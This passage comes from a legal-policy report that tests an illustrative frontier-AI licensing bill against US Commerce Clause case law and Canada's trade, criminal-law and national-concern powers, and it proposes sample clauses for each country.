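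The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed these limits by the same vote in *United States v. Morrison* (2000). Congress had allowed victims of gender-motivated violence to sue their attackers in federal court, and had made numerous findings about how such violence affected travel, employment and medical costs. The majority held that findings alone could not sustain the law, particularly when they relied on reasoning that *Lopez* had rejected. It noted that the Court had so far added up the effects of local activity only when that activity was economic, but it declined to make this an absolute rule. *United States v. James Hill, III* quotes a 2016 Supreme Court decision that states the limit more firmly, allowing effects to be added up "only where" the activity is economic.

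The government won the next major case, *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), reproduced by Justia. Angel Raich and Diane Monson used marijuana for medical reasons, as California law allowed. Monson grew her own, and two caregivers gave Raich locally grown marijuana for free. Federal agents destroyed Monson's six plants. The Court upheld the federal ban six to three, although nobody had sold anything and nothing had crossed a state line.

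Justice Stevens, writing for five of the six, defined economics as "the production, distribution, and consumption of commodities". Home-grown marijuana was a commodity with a large national market, and some of it could enter that market. Congress therefore needed only a rational basis for thinking that an exemption would undermine the wider ban. Justice Scalia agreed with the result, but on the ground that Congress may regulate even non-economic local activity where that is "a necessary part of a more general regulation of interstate commerce" (quoted in Princeton University's *Gonzales v. Raich*, 2005).

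The last limit comes from *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), a challenge to the rule that most Americans must have health insurance or pay a penalty. According to SCOTUSblog's summary of the case (2012), the Court held that the taxing power authorised the rule but the Commerce Clause did not. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that Congress can regulate commerce only where it already exists, so it could set rules for people who bought insurance but could not use the commerce power to order people to buy it.

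According to Willamette Law Online's summary of the case, Roberts wrote the commerce part of his opinion for himself alone. Four justices who would have struck down the whole statute reached the same conclusion about commerce in a joint dissent. Some lawyers therefore doubt that the commerce ruling binds later courts. But in a part of the opinion that four other justices joined, Roberts described the ruling as something the Court "holds", so a drafter should treat it as law.

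### Applying the test to the bill's duties

Most of the bill falls easily within the third category. The local trading company produces a model for customers in many states, and after *Darby* Congress may set conditions on production for a national market. The foreign company's sales fall under the power over commerce with foreign nations, which is at least as broad. The bill should expressly mention training abroad, because American courts also presume that a statute applies only within the United States. Congress can regulate the partnership as it can a company, provided the partnership trains the model for sale. This includes any training in the closed warehouse, which was a difficult case in Australia.

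| Duty | Category | Likely result | Hardest application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence before training | Substantial effects | Valid | A model that only its developer uses |
| Safety framework | Substantial effects | Valid | A developer that has stopped training |
| Incident reports | Instrumentalities, if the incident affects outside networks; otherwise substantial effects | Valid | An incident confined to one laboratory |
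| Independent evaluation | Substantial effects | Valid | A university's unpublished research model |
| Halt orders | Channels for supply; substantial effects for training | Valid | A state hospital system's own model |

*Lopez* would not help the university, although the majority said that Congress cannot regulate every aspect of local schools. The same passage accepted that Congress may regulate commercial activities that also affect education. A laboratory that spends $140 million renting chips for a training run is engaging in commercial activity, even if its purpose is research. The university's non-profit status would not help it either. In *Camps Newfound/Owatonna v. Town of Harrison* (1997) the Court treated a non-profit summer camp in Maine as a participant in interstate commerce and said that federal commercial regulation applies to non-profits.

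The state agency has less protection than its Australian counterpart. In *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* (1985), the Court held that federal wage rules applied to a public bus system and that states must rely mainly on the political process for protection from such laws. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), it unanimously upheld limits on states selling drivers' personal data because the law regulated states as owners of databases. Congress could regulate a state as the developer of a model, but it could not order the state to enforce the Act against others, because that would be commandeering.

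### A model that never leaves the company

Suppose the local trading company trains a second model in Texas, runs it on its own computers there and lets only its employees use it. The company has no customers for this model, so the government has to rely on *Wickard* and *Raich*.

The argument from *Wickard* is that the company no longer has to buy what it makes for itself. If it has 50,000 employees and would otherwise pay $30 a month for each to use a commercial model, its own model removes $18 million a year from the national market. The argument from *Raich* is that private supplies can leak into that market. The company could start selling access at any time, and a thief could copy the weights. If the licence covered only models for sale, a developer could also train a model, claim it was for its own use, and apply for a licence afterwards.

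The company would reply that one bushel of wheat is as good as another, whereas an AI model built around one company's records may be useless to anyone else. This argument has some force for a specialised model, but less for a general-purpose one, which can do much of the same work as its rivals. The company could add that *Wickard* dealt with the combined effects of many small farmers, while only a few companies train models above 10^26 operations. That point may even help the government, because each frontier developer is so large that a court need not add up the effects of many.

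The government should therefore win, especially if the duty is part of a comprehensive licensing scheme. In *Raich* the Court distinguished the gun law in *Lopez*, a short statute on a single subject, from a detailed system for controlling drugs. A one-page Act banning unlicensed training inside companies would be easier to challenge than the same ban within the full illustrative bill.

However, a drafter should not rely too heavily on *Raich*. All five justices in its majority have since left the Court. Justice Thomas, who dissented, wrote in 2021 that the federal ban on growing marijuana within one state might no longer be valid, because the government had stopped enforcing it consistently. An AI law that generously exempts some in-house models but not others could invite a similar complaint.

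### Free open weights

The non-profit charges nothing for its model, but it still distributes a product. If it posts the weights online, people in every state and many other countries can download them, and Congress can regulate that distribution under the first category. Leaving aside the First Amendment, the commerce power therefore strongly supports both evaluation before release and an order stopping further distribution. *Raich* also supports this, because the caregivers in that case supplied their product for free.

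A release is also hard to keep within one state. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, point out that a developer cannot realistically enforce its own ban on using a model in New York. They use this to argue against state regulation, but it also helps Congress show that an open-weights release is interstate by nature.

The non-profit might instead hand out its weights on hard drives at a meeting in one Texas town. If it had trained the model on its own machines, it could argue that the gift was a purely local transaction. Its position would resemble that of Raich's caregivers, and it would probably lose for the same reason. Anyone at the meeting could upload the file, so an exemption for local gifts would defeat the rule for everyone else.

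### A duty to do safety research

None of the bill's clauses requires a developer to study how to make AI safer. Suppose Congress adds a clause 7 requiring a person covered by the Act to spend at least 5 per cent of its AI research budget on safety research. A developer might object that Congress is ordering it to do research, just as Congress ordered people to buy insurance.

That objection is weak, because clause 7 applies only to organisations that train large models, and they can avoid it by not training one. Congress already requires drug companies to run trials before they sell a medicine. The drafter can strengthen this defence by making the research a condition of the training licence. A clause requiring every company with annual revenue above $500 million to conduct AI safety research would be much harder to defend, because it would compel even a supermarket chain that had never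 trained a model to enter a new line of work.

Two situations fall between those examples. The first is a developer that trained a model and then left the business. Congress can require it to protect the weights if it still stores them, but ordering it to continue original research after it has deleted them would look more like the insurance mandate.

The second concerns developers that have only plans. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause, for example, covers a company that plans to spend more than $1 billion but has not yet done so. The government defended the insurance mandate partly on the ground that nearly everyone would eventually need health care, but Roberts refused to let predicted activity justify a present duty. A company planning research on this scale will usually have hired staff and ordered chips, so a drafter could use those actions as the trigger instead of the plan.

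Congress could also use its taxing power, as it did successfully with health insurance. A developer that spends 2 per cent of a $1 billion research budget on safety would be $30 million short of the 5 per cent target, and a tax of half the shortfall would cost it $15 million. Chief Justice Roberts accepted the insurance payment as a tax partly because it was usually much less than the price of insurance and people who paid it had not broken the law. A similar tax on AI developers would encourage safety research but let them pay instead.

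### Writing the connection into the Act

Clause 1 currently mentions neither trade nor a border. An American version could add a jurisdictional element:

> **1. Application.** This Act applies to any person, including a State, who trains an AI model with more than 10^26 operations, if the person:
> (a) supplies the model, or access to it, in interstate or foreign commerce, whether or not for payment;
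> (b) trains the model with chips or computing services that have moved in interstate or foreign commerce; or
> (c) otherwise trains or uses the model in a way that affects interstate or foreign commerce.

Item (b) covers nearly every frontier developer, because factories in Taiwan make most of the chips. In *Scarborough v. United States* (1977) the Court read a similar element in a gun law as requiring only that the gun had crossed a state line at some time. Lower courts have upheld such laws since *Lopez*, but the connection to interstate commerce is weak. In *Jones v. United States* (2000) the Court refused to treat a family home as property used in interstate commerce just because it received gas from another state. Item (c) gives the government another argument if a court thinks imported chips are not enough.

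*Hill* shows that a jurisdictional element can save a law that regulates non-economic conduct. The defendant had punched a colleague who was preparing packages at an Amazon warehouse, and a jury found him guilty of a hate crime. The trial judge set the verdict aside on Commerce Clause grounds, but a federal appeals court reinstated it in 2019. The statute's jurisdictional element required proof that the attack interfered with the victim's commercial or economic activity. A similar element would be useful for any new crimes in an AI law. *Federal Hate Crime Laws and United States v. Lopez*, a law review article, observes that federal courts have been more willing since 1995 to strike down laws on non-economic crime.

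The drawback is that the government has to prove the connection in each case. In *United States v. Bass* (1971), which Rehnquist discussed in *Lopez*, the Court set aside a felon's conviction because prosecutors had proved that he possessed a firearm but had not shown any link with interstate commerce. Before issuing a halt order, an AI regulator should therefore record how the developer obtained its chips and where it supplies its model.

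Congress should also include findings in the Act. *Raich* confirms that findings are not normally required, but they help when the link with commerce is not obvious. Useful findings would be that developers sell model access nationwide, that in-house models replace purchased ones, and that companies can easily turn an in-house model into a commercial product. Congress could also find that AI agents can enter other people's systems across a border, as in the Medicare incident.

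A finding that an AI catastrophe would damage the national economy would give the bill only limited support. The finding is probably true, but violent crime probably damages the economy too, and the majority in *Morrison* refused to base federal power on that effect. The drafter should start with the market for models and present the danger as the reason for regulating it.

### Who argues for federal control

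Much of the American debate assumes that Congress can regulate frontier development and is about whether the states may do so too. In *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, argues that they may not. He points to bioweapons and the cost of training separate models for different states, and concludes that frontier regulation belongs "squarely and exclusively" to the national government, while states should regulate local uses. The Institute for Humane Studies, which supports classical liberal scholarship, funded his research assistance.

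Frazier's conclusion goes further than the cases. The Constitution does not give Congress power over every subject of national importance, and both levels of government can usually regulate commerce until Congress displaces the states. His later paper for the Cato Institute, *The Obstruction Doctrine* (Frazier, 2026), is more cautious about federal power. He argues that the Constitution forbids state laws that obstruct a national market, but that this gives Congress no new authority. If a court struck down a state's AI law and Congress had no listed power over the subject, there would be no rule. His doctrine therefore cannot support the illustrative bill, which still has to pass the test in *Lopez*.

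Perault and Ramaswamy also want Congress to govern the national AI market and the states to focus on harmful uses such as fraud. They write for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups and so has a financial interest in avoiding costly state laws. Their descriptions of how developers work are useful evidence that the market is national, but their estimates of the cost of state laws deserve more caution.

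The White House took a similar position in a March 2026 legislative framework, which called AI development an "inherently interstate phenomenon". MBHB's *Constitutional Collision* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the framework, expects *Raich* to support federal power because people who use AI models consume bandwidth and electricity, which are sold in interstate markets. But that reasoning would cover any activity that uses electricity, including reading at home, and *Lopez* rejected arguments that would leave nothing beyond Congress's reach. The government does not need this argument, because the model is itself a product with a national market.

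MBHB also doubts that a law can cleanly separate development from use, because developers train models on their conversations with users. The illustrative bill largely avoids this problem by counting training operations. The administration might still oppose the bill because it depends on a national regulator, and the administration's framework rejects a new federal rulemaking body for AI. That opposition would be a political obstacle but would not affect Congress's power to create the regulator.

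### Federal charters for AI companies

Congress could take a more entity-based approach by requiring AI companies to incorporate under federal law. At the Constitutional Convention in 1787, the delegates did not adopt James Madison's proposal for an express power to grant charters of incorporation. But in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court held that Congress could create a national bank as a means of carrying out its listed powers. Congress has since chartered railways and many other banks. It can therefore create corporations, which the Commonwealth Parliament cannot do under Australia's corporations power.

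Federal charters became a serious proposal when large companies began doing business across the country under charters from New Jersey, whose law allowed one company to own others. In 1904 James Garfield, who ran the federal Bureau of Corporations, recommended federal licences for companies in interstate commerce. In 1907 President Theodore Roosevelt asked Congress to consider federal licences or charters. The Hepburn bill of 1908 offered a voluntary version, in which companies that registered and disclosed information would gain some protection from antitrust prosecution. Many manufacturers objected to the bill's concessions to unions, while smaller merchants feared that it would favour big business. It died in committee.

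President William Howard Taft tried again in January 1910, proposing voluntary federal charters. His Attorney General, George Wickersham, drafted a bill under which chartered companies would report to the federal government and face limits on owning shares in other companies. Supporters of state authority thought the plan centralised too much power, while some progressives feared that a federal charter would protect large companies from state regulation. *Knight* also made it uncertain whether Congress could charter a company whose main business was manufacturing.

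Demand for charters then declined. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled in *Standard Oil* that the Sherman Act prohibited only unreasonable restraints of trade, which eased companies' fear of prosecution. In 1914 Congress created the Federal Trade Commission, a national business regulator that left state incorporation in place.

A more recent proposal, Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act of 2018, would have required American companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to obtain a federal charter. Their directors would have had to consider employees, customers and communities as well as shareholders, and employees would have elected at least 40 per cent of the board. Congress did not pass the bill. A similar law would probably cover the largest AI developers, but it would miss a well-funded start-up with little revenue.

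An AI charter could instead use the bill's compute threshold, allowing only federally chartered companies to train models above 10^26 operations. The partnership would have to incorporate or stay below the threshold. This condition should be valid under the ruling on health insurance, because it wouldn't require anyone to train a model or form a company. The university and the state agency would need a separate licence or a chartered subsidiary, since Congress could hardly expect a public body to become a private company.

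Converting existing companies to federal charters also presents a difficulty. In *Hopkins Federal Savings & Loan Association v. Cleary* (1935), the Court held that Congress could not let Wisconsin savings associations convert to federal charters when state law did not allow it. The Court has since taken a much broader view of federal power, but it has not overruled the decision. A drafter can avoid the dispute by having a Delaware developer form a new federal subsidiary for its frontier training instead of converting itself.

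A federal charter would give the federal government more control over a developer's board and share ownership than the licence in clause 2 would. But Congress could attach many of the same requirements to the licence, and both the charter and the licence would depend on the commerce power. If a duty is too remote from interstate commerce to impose on a licensed developer, putting it in a charter is unlikely to make it constitutional.

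## Testing the bill against Canada's federal powers

Section 91(2) of the Constitution Act, 1867 gives Parliament power over "Trade and Commerce" and, unlike the American commerce clause, does not expressly limit that power to trade that crosses a border. The literal wording would support most of the illustrative bill, but courts have always read it more narrowly, so a Canadian drafter also has to consider Parliament's powers over criminal law and matters of national concern.

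Unlike its Australian and American counterparts, Canada's federal cabinet can ask the Supreme Court whether a bill would be constitutional before Parliament passes it. A province can also ask its own court of appeal about a federal Act. These questions, called references, led to most of the recent decisions discussed here.

### How courts narrowed the trade power

In *Citizens Insurance Co v Parsons* (1881), the Privy Council in London, then Canada's final court of appeal, upheld an Ontario statute that set standard conditions for fire insurance policies. The insurers had refused to pay after a fire destroyed William Parsons' hardware store, and they argued that only the federal Parliament could regulate their trade. The Privy Council reasoned that if the federal power over "trade and commerce" had its full ordinary meaning, the Constitution would not have needed to list banking and weights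 and measures as separate federal subjects.

The Privy Council held that the trade and commerce power has two branches, one covering trade across provincial or national borders and the other covering general regulation of trade affecting the whole country. Neither lets Parliament regulate the contracts of a particular business within a province, such as a chatbot subscription that a Toronto company sells to a Toronto customer.

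The general branch supported little federal legislation for the next century. In 1919 Parliament created a Board of Commerce to control profiteering after the First World War, and the board ordered clothing shops in Ottawa to limit their profit margins. The Privy Council held the legislation invalid in 1921 on three grounds, each of which would also have ruled out an AI regulator. It said the trade power could not justify this interference with local business, Parliament could not make something a crime merely to gain control of it, and only exceptional circumstances such as war would allow Parliament to rely on its general power.

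The general branch revived in *General Motors v City National Leasing* (1989). City National Leasing rented out fleets of vehicles and claimed that General Motors had given its competitors better financial terms. It sued under the federal competition statute, and General Motors replied that only a province could create a right to sue. The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously upheld the statute and set out five questions:

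1. Is the law part of a general regulatory scheme?
2. Does a regulatory agency oversee the scheme?
3. Does the law concern trade as a whole, rather than a particular industry?
4. Would the provinces, alone or together, be constitutionally unable to pass it?
5. Would leaving out one province jeopardise the scheme elsewhere?

The list is not exhaustive, and a law need not satisfy every item. According to the Library of Parliament, a court must identify the law's pith and substance before it applies the test. If the court decides that the bill is mainly about how AI companies run their business, the government will struggle with the third question.

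### The 2011 Securities Reference

Canada had no national securities regulator in 2010, so the federal government drafted a bill to create one that each province could choose to join. The bill regulated dealer registration, disclosure to investors, insider trading and much else that provincial statutes already covered. The government defended it only under the general branch of the trade power. In *Reference re Securities Act* (2011), the Supreme Court of Canada advised unanimously that the bill was invalid.

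The bill easily satisfied the first two questions. On the third, the Court accepted that preserving capital markets and financial stability is a matter of trade as a whole. But the bill went much further and regulated the daily conduct of brokers and advisers. The Court saw no necessary link between healthy national markets and the registration of a dealer in Saskatchewan. The government argued that securities trading had changed from a local business into a national one. The Court wanted evidence of this, and noted that the bill largely copied the provincial statutes it was meant to replace.

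The Court gave mixed answers to the fourth and fifth questions. The provinces could pass identical laws on registering dealers and delegate their powers to one regulator. But no legislature can bind its successors, so any province could later withdraw. The Court therefore accepted that the provinces could not sustain national data collection or reliably control systemic risk, the danger that one firm's failure sets off others across the financial system.

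The Court also refused to consider whether national regulation would work better, because that is a question of policy. It said the provisions on systemic risk might have been valid on their own but could not save the rest of the bill. Lee (2012) warns against confusing what the Court forbade with what federal politicians later decide is not worth doing. The Court ruled out a full federal takeover of an industry but left Parliament free to deal with the national part of the problem. In *Reference re Pan-Canadian Securities Regulation* (2018), it allowed the federal and provincial governments to combine their powers in a single scheme.

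### Applying the five questions to the bill

| Question | Illustrative bill |
|---|---|
| General scheme | Yes. Licences, reports and orders work together |
| Regulatory agency | Yes. The national regulator |
| Trade as a whole | Doubtful. The duties fall on one small industry |
| Provinces unable to act | Partly. They can license developers but cannot guarantee that every province will continue to |
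| One missing province jeopardises the scheme | Probably, for dangerous models; less clearly for routine duties |

On the third question, the government would argue that businesses in every industry use frontier models, just as they all need capital, but the securities bill failed despite the same point about capital. An entity-based definition would weaken the government's case further, because a law for companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research applies to a small, fixed group. The Court approved of competition law partly because it is not confined to a set group of participants.

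A province might also argue that AI is partly a local matter because research is concentrated in a few places. The Global Legal Post lists national institutes in Edmonton, Montréal and Toronto, and in 2011 the Court treated similar regional differences, such as British Columbia's mining companies and Alberta's oil and gas, as evidence that much of the securities industry was local. But a model trained in Edmonton works the same way in Halifax, and the federal government would not displace decades of provincial regulation.

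The government's best evidence on the fourth and fifth questions would concern data centres. Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026) reports that Bell Canada plans a 1.2-gigawatt AI hub in Saskatchewan. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, the hub could run 800,000 chips. It would be eight times the size of the cluster described earlier and could reach 10^26 operations in under four days. If Saskatchewan stayed out of a provincial licensing scheme, a developer could train a model there and supply it to the rest of the country.

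The 2011 opinion suggests that some of the bill's clauses are more likely to be upheld than others. Incident reports resemble national data collection, and halt orders resemble the emergency measures against systemic risk. The licence looks more like dealer registration, especially if the regulator can refuse it because of the applicant's general competence. A drafter relying on the general branch would do better to keep the incident reports and halt orders (clauses 4 and 6) and leave out the licence (clause 2).

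The other branch of section 91(2), on trade across borders, supports legal duties on the foreign company that sells access to Canadians. In *Caloil v Attorney General of Canada* (1971) the Supreme Court upheld controls on where a company could sell imported petrol, even within one province. But Canadian courts do not let Parliament regulate local production simply because it affects a national market. In *Labatt Breweries v Attorney General of Canada* (1980) the Court struck down national rules on the composition of light beer, although the big brewers sold their brands across the country. A model that the local trading company trains and uses only in Ontario would probably be outside this branch, whereas *Wickard* and *Raich* would bring a similar model in the United States within Congress's power.

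### Criminal law as a basis for licensing

Torys (2020) summarises the test for the criminal law power in section 91(27): the law must in substance contain a prohibition, back it with a penalty, and have a criminal law purpose. A bill can easily be drafted to meet the first two requirements. The third stops Parliament from regulating any subject it likes by attaching a fine. In 1949, for instance, the Supreme Court held that Parliament could not ban margarine under this power, because the ban protected dairy farmers rather than public health.

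The leading modern case shows how much judges can disagree about that purpose. The Genetic Non-Discrimination Act of 2017 made it a crime to require someone to take a genetic test, or reveal the results of one, as a condition of a contract. Quebec referred the Act to its Court of Appeal, which held it invalid. According to York University's *The Scope of the Federal Criminal Law Power* (2020), the court found no "real public health evil" to justify using the criminal law. Parliament had passed the Act against the cabinet's wishes, so even the federal Attorney General argued that it was invalid.

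The Supreme Court of Canada's *Reference re Genetic Non-Discrimination Act* (2020) reversed that decision by five judges to four, but the five gave two sets of reasons:

- Justice Karakatsanis, writing for three judges, said the Act combated genetic discrimination and protected health. She thought it enough that Parliament had a reasoned fear of harm to interests such as privacy, equality and health.
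- Justice Moldaver, writing for two, relied on health alone. People who feared discrimination might avoid tests that could help them.
- Justice Kasirer, writing for the four dissenters, thought the Act mainly regulated insurance and other contracts, which is a provincial subject. He also wanted Parliament to identify a more definite threat.

*Constitutionalism and the Genetic Non-Discrimination Act Reference* (2020) argues that the Act's form did not entirely match its stated aims. An AI law could have the same problem. If its preamble is about bioweapons but most of its clauses deal with record-keeping, a court may decide that the law is really about record-keeping.

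A law against models that help people make biological weapons should satisfy all three sets of reasons, because the threat is definite and concerns life and health. A law against "serious risks", as clause 3 puts it, could cover anything from a pandemic to a biased hiring tool. That law might satisfy Karakatsanis, but Moldaver's approach would support only the parts about health. Moldaver has retired, as has Justice Abella, who joined Karakatsanis, so a drafter should not count on Karakatsanis's broader reasoning.

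Parliament can require licences under its criminal law power. In the *Firearms Reference* (2000), Alberta argued that licensing gun owners and registering their guns was ordinary regulation of property. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because guns are dangerous and Parliament had made it a crime to possess one without complying. Clause 2 could similarly make it an offence to train a frontier model without a licence.

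A pollution case, *R v Hydro-Québec* (1997), is a closer precedent for evaluation. Prosecutors charged the utility with releasing toxic chemicals (PCBs) into a river, contrary to an interim federal order. Hydro-Québec argued that the statute behind the order, which set up a process for assessing substances and deciding how to control them, was regulation and not criminal law. The Court upheld the statute five to four. The majority reasoned that Parliament could not ban every chemical that might do harm, so it needed a way to find out which ones were dangerous. Independent evaluation would likewise identify which AI models are dangerous, and halt orders would resemble the interim order.

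The main warning is the *Assisted Human Reproduction Act Reference* (2010). Parliament had banned practices such as human cloning and had also required licences for much ordinary fertility treatment and research. Quebec challenged most of the licensing system but not the bans. The Supreme Court split four to four, with Justice Cromwell taking a middle position, and found the main licensing provisions unconstitutional. Four judges thought these provisions were meant to promote good medicine rather than suppress something harmful.

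Challengers to an AI licence would argue that most frontier models are more like fertility treatment than guns, because people use them to write letters and software and many have no dangerous abilities. The government would reply that nobody can tell which models are dangerous without testing them. That is a convincing argument for requiring evaluation, but a weaker one for a licence that developers must obtain before training, because there is no model to test yet. The drafter could strengthen the case for the licence by limiting its conditions to security, testing and shutdown.

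The safety framework is the hardest duty to present as a prohibition because it requires developers to write and publish a plan. It would be constitutionally safer as a licence condition limited to the dangers the offence covers.

### National concern and catastrophic AI risk

Section 91 opens with a general power to make laws for the "Peace, Order, and good Government of Canada". Courts allow Parliament to use it for emergencies and for a few permanent matters of national concern, including aeronautics, marine pollution and nuclear energy. Nuclear energy is a helpful precedent for AI, because an accident in one province can harm people in another.

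The current test comes from *References re Greenhouse Gas Pollution Pricing Act* (2021), in which Saskatchewan, Ontario and Alberta challenged a federal minimum price on carbon emissions. The Supreme Court upheld the minimum price six to three. Under the test, the federal government must first show that the matter is of enough concern to the whole country to warrant consideration. The matter must then be specific, identifiable and different in kind from anything provincial, and the provinces must be unable to deal with it. Finally, the court weighs the effect on provincial power against the effect on other interests if Parliament cannot act.

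A matter defined as "artificial intelligence" would fail the second step, because hospitals, schools and shops all use AI and a federal power over it would reach into most provincial subjects. "Minimum national standards to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier models" is narrower, because it covers few developers and can use a definite technical threshold. The carbon law was similarly limited, since it covered a minimum price rather than every way of reducing emissions.

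On provincial inability, the Court asked whether one province's failure to act would cause grave harm outside its borders. In the carbon case, figures showed that rising emissions in Alberta and Saskatchewan had offset much of the reduction elsewhere. A catastrophe from a frontier model would cross provincial borders, but none has happened, so the evidence would have to come from evaluations and smaller incidents. In December 2026 the federal government was dealing with an apparent attack on its export control system that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) describes the attack as AI-enabled. Cases like this show that AI can assist a serious cyberattack, but not that a provincial regulator would be unable to supervise the developer.

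The final step favours a law that limits its intrusion on provincial power. The federal carbon price applied only where a province's own system was too weak, so provinces kept their choice of method. An AI law could likewise let each province set its own rules for frontier AI and apply the federal rules only where the province's fell below the national minimum. The drawback is delay, because a dispute about whether Quebec's evaluations are good enough could last longer than a training run.

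A second decision shows how a federal law can be held invalid for giving officials too much discretion. Under the Impact Assessment Act, the federal government reviewed large projects such as mines and dams, and could stop those whose harmful effects were not in the public interest. Those effects were supposed to involve federal subjects, such as fisheries. In *Reference re Impact Assessment Act* (2023), the Supreme Court held the main scheme invalid by five judges to two. The majority found that officials could decide on wider grounds, including a project's overall sustainability, and that the Act defined federal effects too broadly. Despite the carbon ruling two years earlier, the majority did not accept that a project's greenhouse gas emissions gave Parliament control over the whole project.

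Clause 6 of the illustrative bill has this defect because it states no ground for halting a model. A regulator could use it to stop a model that might displace office workers or use too much provincial electricity. The clause should allow a halt only to prevent the catastrophic harm that justifies the Act, and the regulator should have to give reasons based on that harm.

### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

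The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. Its purpose clause relied on two of these powers. The Act would regulate international and interprovincial trade in AI systems and prohibit conduct that could cause serious harm. The drafters relied on the border branch of the trade power, which avoided much of the 2011 opinion but left AI systems made and used within one province largely outside the regulatory duties.

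A business responsible for a "high-impact" system would have had to assess and reduce its risks, keep records, publish a description and report material harm to the minister. The minister could order an audit or make the business stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. AIDA therefore had counterparts to clauses 3 to 6 of the illustrative bill, but it did not require a licence. It also contained rules on the use of anonymised data in AI (Scassa, 2023, *Regulating AI in Canada*). Separate criminal offences covered the worst conduct, such as releasing a system while knowing that it was likely to cause serious injury, if the system then caused such injury.

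Researchers at the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute argued that this choice of powers could limit the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, and that another power would suit the task better, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act is currently in the committee stage*. National concern is the obvious alternative, because it requires neither a sale across a border nor a crime. But the researchers were discussing a law on AI in general, and national concern is much more likely to support a law on catastrophic risk.

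Law professor Kristen Thomasen told the parliamentary committee, in evidence published by openparliament.ca, that criminal penalties should apply only to serious wrongdoing, whereas a good AI law should reduce as many harms as possible. She would have preferred to start the Act again. In *Strategic Compliance*, Macfarlane notes that AIDA did not address human rights and raises the possibility that its drafters were avoiding a conflict with the provinces.

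Ministers defended AIDA by arguing that leaving details to regulations would let the law keep up with the technology, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged the committee to pass the bill quickly. But leaving "high-impact" undefined weakened the bill constitutionally, because a judge reading it could not have identified the harm it was aimed at. The minister later proposed a list that included AI used in hiring and health care, which are mostly provincial subjects. The offence of knowingly releasing a dangerous system would probably have survived a challenge, but the wider regime was less likely to.

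No court had to decide whether the bill was constitutional, because Bill C-27 died with every other unfinished government bill when the Governor General prorogued Parliament on 6 January 2025, on the Prime Minister's advice. *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* treats AIDA as a conflict between the government's economic aims and Canadians' concerns about society, which suggests that the bill's problems were as much political as constitutional.

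### Federal proposals in 2026

The government did not revive AIDA. CityNews' *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (2026) describes two narrower bills introduced in June 2026. Bill C-34 would require companies behind AI chatbots to act "responsibly", which includes reducing harmful content and having a protocol for users in crisis. Bill C-36 would replace the private-sector privacy law and require organisations to be open about significant automated decisions. A new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission would enforce both. Fines under the privacy bill could reach $25 million or 5 per cent of global revenue.

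Nichols (2026), in *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*, reported that AI minister Solomon promised in September that the regulator would have "teeth". But Narcity's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* reports that the commission is expected to take 18 months to set up once Parliament approves it. The chatbot duties also concern what users see, so they would do little about a model that is still in training or that a developer keeps for itself.

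The government has preferred voluntary agreements on frontier models. In November it signed a France-led declaration with other governments and companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Canada's Cohere. According to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, the signatories promised to share information and develop early warnings of serious cyber and "AI control" incidents. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a University of Ottawa law professor, told the outlet that this would never work without regulators to follow up. In December, Solomon called for a global AI safety board modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, and gave the Canadian AI Safety Institute $2 million for research on cyber defence.

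A binding treaty would help Canada's Parliament less than Australia's. In the *Labour Conventions* case (1937) the Privy Council held that signing a treaty gives the federal Parliament no extra power to carry it out. If Canada promised other countries that it would license frontier developers, it might need the provinces' help to keep that promise.

### The version with the best chance

An Act aimed at **companies** is the safest design in Australia but the riskiest in Canada. Parliament can incorporate companies that operate across the country, but *Parsons* held that creating a company does not give Parliament power over its ordinary business. A developer could also incorporate in a province. An Act aimed at **AI systems** in general has the same problem as AIDA, which is that it covers too many provincial subjects. The best option is an Act aimed at specified catastrophic **harms**, resting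 mainly on the criminal law power, with national concern as the second argument.

The ratings below assume a bill limited to those harms, and use the same scale as the Australian table.

| Duty | General trade | Criminal law | National concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence before training | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Safety framework | Low to moderate | Moderate as a licence condition; low on its own | Moderate |
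| Incident reports | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Independent evaluation | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Moderate |
| Halt orders | Moderate | Moderate to high | Moderate |

A Canadian clause 1 could read:

> **1. Offence and application.**
> (a) No person may train an AI model with more than 10^26 operations, or supply one in Canada, except as this Act allows. Contravention is an offence.
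> (b) The purpose of this Act is to prevent a model from causing or helping to cause the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in a single event.
> (c) The regulator may refuse a licence, impose a condition or order a halt only for that purpose.
> (d) This Act binds the federal and provincial governments.

The figure of 50 people comes from California's definition of catastrophic risk. California also counts property damage above $1 billion, which the Canadian clause omits because purely financial loss looks less like a criminal law matter. "Serious incident" in clause 4 needs the same limit, so that a developer would report an escaped model or stolen weights but not an offensive answer.

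The offence applies to every test developer that trains in Canada, including the partnership, the non-profit and the provincial agency, because a criminal prohibition does not depend on a developer's legal form or on whether anyone pays for its model. The foreign company commits the offence when it supplies an unevaluated model to Canadians. Parliament can also base that part of the offence on its power over international trade.

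Duties unrelated to catastrophe should go in a separate Act so that a challenge to rules on hiring tools or consumer contracts would not endanger the halt power. The provinces could then legislate for the parts outside Parliament's jurisdiction. The federal cabinet should refer the catastrophic-risk bill, with evidence from model evaluations, to the Supreme Court before the licensing rules take effect. The Court rejected the securities bill partly because the government had not proved its facts, and a developer under a halt order would raise the same objection.

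## How Australia's company law schemes failed and were rebuilt

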